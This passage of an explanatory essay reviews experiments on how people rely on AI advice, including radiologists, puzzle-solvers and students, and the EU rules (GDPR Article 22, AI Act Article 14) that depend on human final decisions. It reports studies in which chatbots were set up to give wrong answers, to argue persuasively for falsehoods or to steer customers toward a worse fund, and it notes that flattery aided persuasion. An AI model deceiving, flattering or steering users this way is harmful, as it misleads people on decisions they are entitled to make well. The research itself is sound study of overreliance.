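The false marks did not change how often the very experienced readers called a scan unremarkable. That group had only three people, so the result may be due to those individuals as much as to their experience.

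Very experienced radiologists did much worse in the mammography experiment, partly because the scan study compared false marks with no marks, which is a fairer test. The form of the advice may also matter, because an expert can inspect and dismiss a marked spot on a scan, whereas a BI-RADS category is an assessment of the whole image and gives the expert nothing specific to check.

Experience helped in both studies, but it didn't reliably predict who would benefit from AI in the chest X-ray experiment. Agarwal and colleagues report that 48% of their radiologists became more accurate with the AI's predictions, and cite two further analyses of which ones did. Accuracy without the AI wasn't a reliable predictor either, but radiologists who had a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

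### Advice with and without discretion

None of these experiments randomly assigned some doctors to accept the AI's answer. The mammography study and the two trials with planted errors gave every doctor full discretion and varied only the advice or the warnings. They show that doctors often fail to recognise wrong advice, but they had no comparison group with less discretion. Doctors also had full discretion in the chest X-ray experiment and the aneurysm study, which compared the same doctors' performance with and without AI help, and in the GPT-4 trials, which compared doctors who had GPT-4 with doctors who did not. Chanda and colleagues compared the same doctors before and after they saw the advice, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look.

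We can still learn something about full delegation, because its accuracy is the accuracy of the AI alone. Delegation would have been more accurate than the doctors on the written cases in the 2024 trial and on the skin questions. It would also have been more accurate than most of the radiologists at reading chest X-rays, except in cases where the AI was uncertain.

Having the final say helped doctors when the AI's advice was wrong. If the AI had made the decisions alone, all 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions would have been rated incorrectly, but even the inexperienced radiologists rated about a fifth of them correctly. The doctors who used CORA kept their right answer in 31 of the 48 cases in which its answer was wrong. These results do not support the claim that having the final say causes people to rely more on bad advice.

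## Chatbot users who decide for themselves

Someone who asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude whether to change jobs almost always makes the final decision themselves. In recent experiments, people with this freedom often followed a chatbot's wrong answers even when they could question it, and sometimes gave up a right answer of their own.

Chatbot advice differs from the forecasts and risk scores in the earlier experiments. Irlenbusch's survey *Human Trust in AI* (2026) lists interactivity, social presence and fluency among the features that conversational systems add. The share-price forecasters saw only a number and a stated average error, whereas a chatbot usually gives reasons, and its reasons for a wrong answer can sound as good as those for a right one. Users also often ask before forming their own view, so they have nothing to compare with the chatbot's answer.

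Chatbot users rarely know how accurate the chatbot is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants judged from game-show transcripts whether people were lying. Advice from a poor AI system made them less accurate than they were alone, but their accuracy recovered once they learned how poor the system was. A useful accuracy figure is harder to give chatbot users, because a single average would have to cover everything from spelling to tax law.

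### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven problems of this kind. About two thirds of them could choose to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o on any problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on roughly half of the problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short explanation either way.

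| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problems on which people consulted it | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer after consulting it | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Correct answers, including problems on which they didn't consult it | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right.

The 79.8% overstates the harm, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy of 14.3 percentage points, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure. If the chatbot affected only the 52.8% of answers for which people consulted it, accuracy on those answers fell by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points. The same calculation for right advice gives a rise of about 46 points.

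Access to the chatbot therefore did more good than harm overall, even though it was wrong half the time. We can estimate how often it would have to be right for people to break even. If it is right on a share q of the problems and people use it as they did here,

accuracy with access = q × 71.0% + (1 − q) × 31.5%

This is higher than 45.8% when q is above 14.3 / 39.5, or about 0.36. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, people would get about 69% of the problems right. They would still accept many of its rare wrong answers, but they would lose more by failing to consult it.

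Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They identify it by users' accuracy rising and falling with the chatbot's. But users who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would show the same pattern, so accuracy doesn't measure how much people thought. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a system can be sensible if it usually performs better than the user.

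Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. Chatbot users rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, but were only about 5 points more accurate. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot happened to give them more wrong answers.

### Payment and feedback

In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, 450 people solved the same kinds of problem online. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they had got it right. The others got neither bonuses nor feedback. Everyone also solved one problem without the chatbot.

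| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed a right answer after consulting it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy on the problem without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |

People with the bonus and feedback rejected wrong answers more than twice as often, and Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination reduces cognitive surrender. The accuracy figures suggest a smaller benefit, if any. Compared with working alone, getting wrong answers from the chatbot lowered people's accuracy by 11.7 percentage points without the bonus and feedback and by 18.7 points with them. Both groups lost a similar share of the right answers they would otherwise have given, 28% and 29%.

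So the bonus and feedback seem to have made people better at the puzzles, and people who can solve a puzzle have a reason to reject a wrong answer to it. There is little sign that they were any more likely to keep their own right answers. This comparison is rough because each person solved only one problem without the chatbot. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the bonus and the feedback.

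In a further experiment, Shaw and Nave gave people a 30-second time limit. The limit made them less accurate but hardly changed how often they followed the chatbot's wrong answers (72% with the limit and 75% without).

### Arguing with the chatbot

Participants in the puzzle experiments could ask the chatbot anything, but its answer to each puzzle was fixed in advance. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a chatbot defends a wrong answer. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered them again. In most of the experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, told to argue as persuasively as possible for a given answer, whether or not it was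 true. The students read that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically.

The third experiment, with 420 students, was the hardest test for the chatbot because in the last of the five rounds it argued against correct answers that students had given with an average confidence of 95%. For some students, the chatbot had been right in all four earlier rounds, and for others it had been wrong in all four. Half of the groups learned the correct answer after each round. Instead of a conversation, some students got a one-line hint giving the chatbot's answer.

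| Share who gave up their right answer | Chatbot right in earlier rounds | Chatbot wrong in earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, students didn't detectably learn to distrust a chatbot that had misled them four times in a row. The 10-point difference in the second row could be due to chance. Students who got feedback learned quickly, and only 21% gave up their right answer.

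But feedback also taught students to trust a chatbot that had been right, and 67% of them then accepted its first wrong answer. This situation is closer to ordinary use than a chatbot that is always wrong, because people mostly use models that answer most of their questions well. A good record is a sound reason to rely on a chatbot, but users can't tell from it which answers will be wrong.

Overall, 42% of students gave up their right answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint. Conversation lets people probe an argument for weaknesses, but it also gives the chatbot a chance to answer their objections. The conversations averaged about six messages in the first two experiments. In the second, the chatbot was slightly less successful in longer conversations, which could mean either that asking questions helped students resist or that sceptical students asked more of them.

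The students could sometimes tell a good argument from a bad one. In the first two experiments, the opening conversations covered questions whose answers the students felt sure of. When the chatbot disagreed with them, 84% switched to its answer if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. The final conversation covered a question they were much less sure about. In the first experiment, 76% then switched to a right answer and 82% to a wrong one, a difference that chance could explain.

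Jones and colleagues suggest that people need some knowledge of a subject to detect a false argument about it. If so, chatbot users would have trouble detecting false arguments from a chatbot, because they tend to ask about things they don't know.

These results probably exaggerate the danger from ordinary mistakes, since the chatbot was set up to persuade and allowed to make things up. They apply more directly to a model that a company or a criminal has designed to mislead people. Students were poor at recognising the deception. In the first experiment, those with the consistently wrong chatbot thought it was about as likely to be making errors as to have been instructed to argue for wrong answers.

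### A choice between two investment funds

Companies do have reasons to steer customers. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had participants set up a savings plan and choose between two providers whose funds followed the same index. One provider charged a lower commission on each purchase, and the other took a smaller percentage of the final value. If someone pays in x per period, with a commission b and a percentage fee a, the amount they end up with is proportional to

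(x − b) × (1 − a)

The fund's returns multiply the amount left after fees equally for both providers, so the provider that leaves more is better however the market moves. Suppose that provider A charges €1 and then 4% of the rest, while provider B charges €4 and then 1%. For someone paying in €50, A leaves 49 × 0.96 = €47.04 and B leaves 46 × 0.99 = €45.54. For someone paying in €200, A leaves €191.04 and B leaves €194.04. They are equal at €100. Participants had a financial stake in the choice, and anyone who saw how the fees worked could do the arithmetic with a calculator.

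Without advice, about 64% of people chose the better provider, according to the University of Bayreuth (2026). That share rose to about 87% when a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini promoted the better provider, and fell to about 34% when it promoted the worse one.

The two effects should be compared as shares of the people each kind of advice could change. Out of 100 people, about 64 would have chosen the better provider on their own, and bad advice led a net 29 of them, or 46%, to the worse one. Good advice led about 24 of the other 36, or 66%, to the better provider. People therefore responded more to good advice, but they still often followed bad advice.

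Some participants learned that the chatbot belonged to their bank, which might benefit from their choice. This didn't measurably weaken its influence, whether it promoted the better or the worse provider. Human advisers who earned a commission for promoting one of the providers also influenced people, but less. The share of people who chose the promoted provider was 9.9 percentage points higher with the bank's chatbot than with these advisers when that provider was the better one, and 13.6 points higher when it was the worse one.

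### Following advice because of its label

People might follow a chatbot because its arguments are good, or just because they think an AI is likely to be right. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) tested the effect of knowing that advice comes from an AI, using an investment game with real payoffs for both players. Their 2023 conference abstract, *Overtrust in Algorithms*, describes the design.

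One player can keep some money or send all of it to a partner, in which case it triples. The partner then either returns half or keeps everything. With €10 at stake, a player who sends the money gets back €15 or nothing. If p is the chance that the partner returns half, sending the money pays on average when

15p > 10, or p > 2/3

In one round, the player saw the new partner's past decisions and got advice labeled as coming from either an AI or an expert. If the partner had kept everything in most earlier rounds, advice to send the money went against the evidence. Players had no experience suggesting that the advice was better than their own judgment.

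Klingbeil and colleagues found that just knowing that advice came from an AI made people rely on the advice too much. They followed it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. This often left them worse off and had undesirable effects on other people. In the study's game, for instance, a player who wrongly distrusts a reliable partner keeps €10, when both could have had €15.

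Unlike the algorithm appreciation that Logg and colleagues found, this extra reliance often did harm, and it resembles the strong form of automation bias.

The effect of the label may not be robust, however. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, used a simplified version of the game with 71 participants, nearly all aged 18 to 24. They were no more likely to follow advice labelled as ChatGPT's than advice labelled as another participant's, with or without time pressure. The study was small, and its participants saw a summary of an opponent's last three moves instead of playing against a real partner, so it doesn't refute the original result. But it makes the size of the effect hard to guess for people who now use chatbots every day.

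### Warmth, stated confidence and sources

Developers can change how a model presents its answers, though they can't easily change what users know. A useful change in presentation would make people follow fewer wrong answers without making them reject right ones.

A warmer manner doesn't seem to do this. Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, asked 462 working adults six questions that involved comparing populations. After each answer, an AI recommended the other option. For half the participants, it also acknowledged their perspective, called their first answer understandable and tailored its message to them. The others got the same recommendation in neutral language.

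An understanding manner multiplied the odds that people would switch from a right answer to a wrong one by 1.51, and from a wrong answer to a right one by 1.80. If 30% of people would have switched in each case with the neutral AI, about 39% would give up a right answer and 44% would correct a wrong one with the understanding AI. The difference between the two effects was not significant, so whether the understanding manner improves decisions depends mainly on how often the AI is right. The experiment can't show which part of the manner mattered, because the understanding AI's messages were friendlier, more personal and somewhat longer.

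Flattery may work in a similar way. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, it was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, though this is only a correlation. A chatbot that agrees with a user's mistaken view creates a different problem, because it gives the user no reason to reconsider. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

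Statements of confidence ought to help more, since they could warn users about particular answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and finds that expressions of uncertainty can change how much people rely on a language model. But they improve decisions only if the model is less confident when it is wrong and people notice. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants saw chatbot answers on gardening, maths and medicine with various indicators of confidence. They rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.77 on average and incorrect ones at 3.62, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Even with the indicators, they could hardly tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

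According to the same review, explanations can make people rely more on AI without improving the decisions people and AI make together. Access to sources can help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust in an answer they barely support. This may have happened with the skin doctors who used CORA.

Explanations may work better when they are adapted to how much the user already trusts the system. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) gave people reasons in favour of the AI's advice when their trust was low and reasons against it when their trust was high. The participants were laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Adapting the explanations reduced inappropriate reliance (accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice) by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. To use this method in an ordinary chatbot, a developer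 would have to estimate each user's trust during the conversation.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. People who knew more about chatbots did better when it was wrong. Advice to trust chatbots less would therefore make users do worse when the chatbot is right, whereas a better understanding of where chatbots fail might not.

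### How often people hand over personal decisions

Surveys show that many people consult chatbots about decisions, but provide less evidence of how many let the chatbot decide. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 836 British retail investors, in which 54% had used AI to get investment information and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of ChatGPT, which more than 700 million people used each week at the time. In most messages, users asked for information or practical guidance.

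*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly for lost autonomy in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. An AI system classified the conversations by whether they risked distorting a user's beliefs, replacing the user's value judgments or leading the user to act against their own values. Severe risks appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked for complete scripts for personal messages and appeared to send them word for word. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more of these risks, so training a model only to please its users might make the problem worse.

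One in a thousand is a low rate, but on a service with hundreds of millions of users it would still mean many conversations. It also doesn't measure actual harm. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that chat records show what people write next, but mostly not what they privately believe or later decide. A user who asks "Should I leave him?" and writes "thanks, I will" may have made up her mind weeks earlier, while another may follow the advice the next day without having replied.

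### Leaving the decision to the user

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, express neither more nor less confidence than it has, avoid flattery, and not encourage reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for working code may be happy to rely on Claude to write it, but may not be if they are trying to learn how to do it themselves.

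OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, which includes avoiding sycophancy and expressing uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on supporting users' ties with other people and not encouraging emotional reliance.

Leaving the decision to users does not by itself protect them from a wrong answer. Everyone in the chatbot experiments was free to reject the advice, and many followed it when it was wrong. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment had even read a warning that the adviser might be mistaken. When a chatbot adds "but it's your decision" to a false statement, it repeats what users already know and doesn't help them find the error.

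The freedom to decide still helped people when the chatbot was wrong. They got 31.5% of those puzzles right in Shaw and Nave's experiments, and would have got none of them right if they had been obliged to submit the chatbot's answers. As in the experiments with doctors, nothing here suggests that the freedom to decide caused people to rely on bad advice. But none of these experiments compared a chatbot that recommends an option with one that only sets out the considerations, so they can't show whether a less directive chatbot would leave people better off. It might lead them to follow fewer wrong recommendations, but also fewer right ones.

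Whether it helps to leave a decision to the user probably depends on what the user knows that the model doesn't. Suppose a tenant asks whether to break her lease, and the chatbot tells her that the penalty is one month's rent when it is three. Leaving the choice to her doesn't correct this mistake, but she could find it herself if the chatbot also told her which clause to check. She knows far more than the model does about whether she would be happier living nearer her sister, so on that question the developers' advice to leave the decision to her makes a good decision more likely.

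## European law that relies on a human making the final decision

European legislators treat a person's power to change an algorithm's output as a safeguard for the people affected by the decision. Data protection law restricts decisions made by a machine alone, and the EU's AI Act will require the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can overrule them. Experiments so far suggest that the person in charge will often miss the algorithm's errors. But the rules also serve aims other than accuracy, so the experiments alone can't establish whether the rules are worth having.

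### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody invokes it.

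An organisation may still automate a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Even then, the person must be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

A human can therefore get involved at two points. A caseworker may decide every application after seeing a score, which takes the decision outside a literal reading of Article 22. Or a computer may decide, and a caseworker reviews the result only if the applicant objects. The caseworker then often has the applicant's account of what the computer got wrong, which routine review lacks.

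If the word "solely" is read literally, an organisation could avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every decision. Green (2022) warns in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such rules may encourage this. Data protection authorities have tried to prevent it. A working party of EU authorities wrote in 2018 guidance, which Green cites, that oversight must be meaningful and that reviewers need the authority and competence to change the result. The British regulator advised in 2020 that a decision isn't exempt from Article 22 just because a human has "rubberstamped" it. Both also warned that decisions should count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often.

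### When a credit score is itself the decision

The 2023 judgment concerned a woman called OQ in the court papers. A lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the loan decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to an administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice whether the score was itself an automated decision.

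Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects a person. The Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a credit score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the score automatically. The effect was significant, since the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because the banks drew strongly on the score, it counted as a decision in its own right.

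The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank couldn't explain it because banks generally don't have that information. The judgment still allows credit scoring, but when lenders rely on a score this heavily, the agency must qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22 and provide the safeguards that go with it.

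A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, points out that the result depends on the German court's factual finding about what banks do. The same score might not be a decision if lenders often granted loans to people with low scores. According to DataGuidance, Hamburg's data protection authority drew the wider conclusion that an AI system's suggestions could also count as decisions if they play a significant role in what people then decide.

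The Court had to decide whether the score in practice determines who gets a loan. How often lenders follow the score is good evidence of that, but it can't prove over-reliance. Even a perfectly accurate score would count as a decision if every bank followed it, and applicants would still be entitled to information about its logic.

But this approach could give a bank an incentive to encourage its staff to override scores more often, to show that they really decide. If the staff can't tell which scores are wrong, most of the extra overrides will affect applicants whose scores were right.

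### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates high-risk systems more strictly than any others it permits. Some are stand-alone systems used in fields listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, migration and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Others are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

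Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

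- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires deployers, such as a hospital or benefits office, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer whose managers reprimand staff for overriding the system would have trouble meeting this requirement, since the staff would lack authority in practice. If the provider had hidden the override button in a submenu, it would have trouble meeting Article 14.

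Most of these duties concern what overseers are able to do, and the Act sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, since planted errors misled many doctors in the Pakistani trial despite their training.

When a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces on a camera to a database, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. The second check adds less if both reviewers see the same blurred image and suggested name, since they may well make the same mistake.

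The Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a regulator could take that to mean these people must catch errors in practice. Nobody has had to settle this yet, because the duties do not apply until late 2027 at the earliest.

### When the duties apply

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26.

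| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the first group of duties would have started. Legislators did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. Their stated reasons for the delay were that technical standards and guidance were late and that countries had been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the rules.

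The high-risk rules will cover a system already in use before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. For example, if VioGén 2 counts as a high-risk AI system and its design stays much the same, Spanish police could use it until then without Article 14 applying.

For some products, Article 14 may never apply in full. The Parliament and Council told the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product-safety law already gives equal or better protection, so that the Commission can limit the Act's requirements there. They also softened a general duty on AI literacy, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The separate duty to choose competent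 and trained overseers for high-risk systems remains.

Technical standards should eventually set out in detail how providers can meet requirements such as Article 14. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission is to request the necessary standards without undue delay. It must still write guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, but has no deadline for them. Until the standards and guidelines appear, the data protection authorities' advice on meaningful review is the closest thing offices have to guidance on what a reviewer should do.

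### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on defendants and loans with Yiling Chen, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Another 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them depend on an ability to oversee algorithms that most people have not shown in tests.

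Green thinks even requiring meaningful human involvement fails. This requirement usually means that reviewers can disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Judges can already disagree with algorithms, but doing so often makes their decisions worse. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the output. Green thinks the difficulty arises because agencies buy algorithms that predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

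The Zurich experiment fits this account well, since people there who could adjust a model's predictions made them slightly less accurate. But a reviewer can catch some of an algorithm's mistakes without predicting better than it overall. The call screeners in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores because they could read records that the software had misread. Green mentions that study in half a sentence before citing contrary evidence. His generalisation is most likely to hold where the reviewer has no information that the algorithm lacks.

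Green's second criticism is that oversight rules legitimise bad tools. A government can promote an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, then answer critics by saying that staff make the final decision. If something goes wrong, it can blame the staff. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the system's sellers chose to deploy it, Green holds them more responsible than the detectives.

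Green also criticises a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on a defendant named Loomis. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it can never change a sentence, and that a court with doubts about the score's accuracy should have examined them itself instead of leaving them to judges.

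These cases show that officials sometimes use human oversight to deflect criticism, but not that oversight rules lead governments to adopt more bad tools than they otherwise would. Testing that would require comparing similar agencies with and without such rules, which Green's survey doesn't do.

Another of his arguments does not depend on how well people catch errors. He thinks some uses of algorithms, such as facial recognition by police, are unjust even when the output is accurate, and that effective oversight would only make them harder to oppose. Someone who considers these uses acceptable has no reason to be persuaded by this argument.

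### Evidence before use

Green doesn't want algorithms to decide alone. He proposes that, before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency justify in writing both the algorithm and any human oversight it plans. The agency would first have to show that using the algorithm wouldn't cross a "red line" such as violating fundamental rights. The algorithm's role would then depend on how trustworthy it has proved in rigorous tests and how much the decision calls for individual judgment.

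| | Little need for individual judgment | Great need for individual judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only humans decide | Only humans decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only humans decide |

In the top-left and bottom-right cells, humans decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, Green would have the agency test the combination, first on laypeople because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who will use the algorithm. Even if the algorithm is accurate, the agency would also have to show that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then review the report and could reject the proposal. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance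 technology, which city departments may use only with the city council's approval. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm.

Green wrote before the EU adopted the AI Act, and the final text includes a small part of what he proposed. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private deployers must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, and describe how they will carry out human oversight, but they don't have to show that the oversight works. For example, a town council could accurately describe a review by two trained caseworkers without knowing whether they would catch any wrong scores.

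His proposal favours leaving decisions to humans where evidence is missing, which does harm if humans alone decide badly. In the American city where Angelova and colleagues studied bail, most judges would have done better by following the algorithm more often. Even a sound experiment could also mislead an agency about what happens in a busy office. Still, a trial on a few hundred old cases is a modest requirement for software that will score thousands of families.

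### Reasons for a human decision other than accuracy

A defender of the European rules can answer that they were always meant to do more than catch errors. Green himself makes much of this case. Some decisions call for judgment about a person's circumstances that fixed rules can't provide, many people find it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them, and people affected by automated decisions often get no real chance to inspect or challenge those decisions. A woman who asks for emergency housing may reasonably want someone to hear her out, give reasons and answer for them, even if that person's decision is no more accurate than the computer's.

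The formal power to change a score doesn't by itself guarantee people a hearing, reasons or accountability. An official who approves a person's file in ten seconds hasn't heard that person out and can't give any reason beyond the score. Accountability can even suffer if the official takes the blame for software that a manager chose. People who value human decisions for the sake of dignity therefore have as much reason to object to token review as those who care about accuracy.

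The right to contest a decision seems easier to defend. Someone who objects can point to a wrong income figure or a missing medical letter, which gives the reviewer new information about the case. Green criticizes it on practical grounds: the burden falls on people whom the decision has already harmed, many don't know that they can object, and a remedy may come too late. These problems are a reason to make objecting quick and easy, and perhaps to shift some staff time from approving every score to reviewing objections.

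Some overseers do correct errors, as the screeners in Allegheny County show. Green's proposal allows for this, because an agency with such staff could present its evidence and go ahead. He and the defenders of oversight rules disagree about agencies that have no evidence either way. Green would presume that their oversight doesn't work, while the European rules let them proceed if they meet the formal requirements.

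### A caseworker who accepts 98 of 100 scores

Suppose Marta works in a benefits office where software recommends whether to grant hardship payments. In one month, she reviews 100 recommendations and rejects two. Spanish police officers reportedly change VioGén's scores almost as rarely.

Under Article 22, a regulator would ask whether the software had in effect made the decisions alone. Her high rate of agreement would be a warning sign, but the regulator would learn more from whether she opened the files, how long she spent on them and whether she could overrule the software without asking a manager. Notes on the 98 cases would count in her favour if they mentioned facts beyond the score.

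The reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment makes the refusals especially relevant. If the software recommended refusal in 20 of the 100 cases and Marta overrode two of those recommendations, 18 of the 20 applicants (90%) were refused. If she instead overrode two recommendations to grant, all 20 were refused. She followed the software in 98% of cases either way, but only in the second case did a bad score always lead to a refusal. It is uncertain whether the judgment covers Marta's office, because the Court was concerned about a score that one organisation passes to another, and her office both holds the score and makes the decision.

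Under the AI Act, an inspector would look for instructions that explain the software's limits, a screen on which Marta can reject a recommendation, and proof of her training and authority. The office could have most of this ready before she opened her first file, so the inspector would learn little from it about how she reviewed the 100 cases. Her performance would be relevant only if the Act's word "effectively" were read strictly.

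Under Green's proposal, the office would need test results before launching the software. It could have caseworkers use the software on old applications with known correct answers, including some the software had got wrong, and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who worked without it.

The office could also check Marta's work by asking a colleague to decide 50 of the 98 accepted cases without seeing the software's recommendations. If the colleague reached the same result in 49, Marta probably had good reason to accept most of the recommendations. If they agreed on only 35, the office would have 15 cases to reopen.

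## Ways to design the final decision step

Marta sees the software's recommendation on every application and can then decide as she likes. Her office could instead have her decide before seeing the recommendation, show it to her only in some cases, or let the software handle some applications without her. Researchers have tested these and other arrangements, mostly in short experiments with students or online participants. If an arrangement only makes people rely less on an algorithm, they will reject some good advice along with the bad. It helps much more if it makes them better at telling good advice from bad.

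### People with AI compared with the better of the two alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. The paper expresses each difference in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

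| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for choices between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
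| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people on average, but using only the person or only the AI, whichever was better, would have helped more. The last row in effect compares full discretion with full delegation, and delegation did better by about half a standard deviation.

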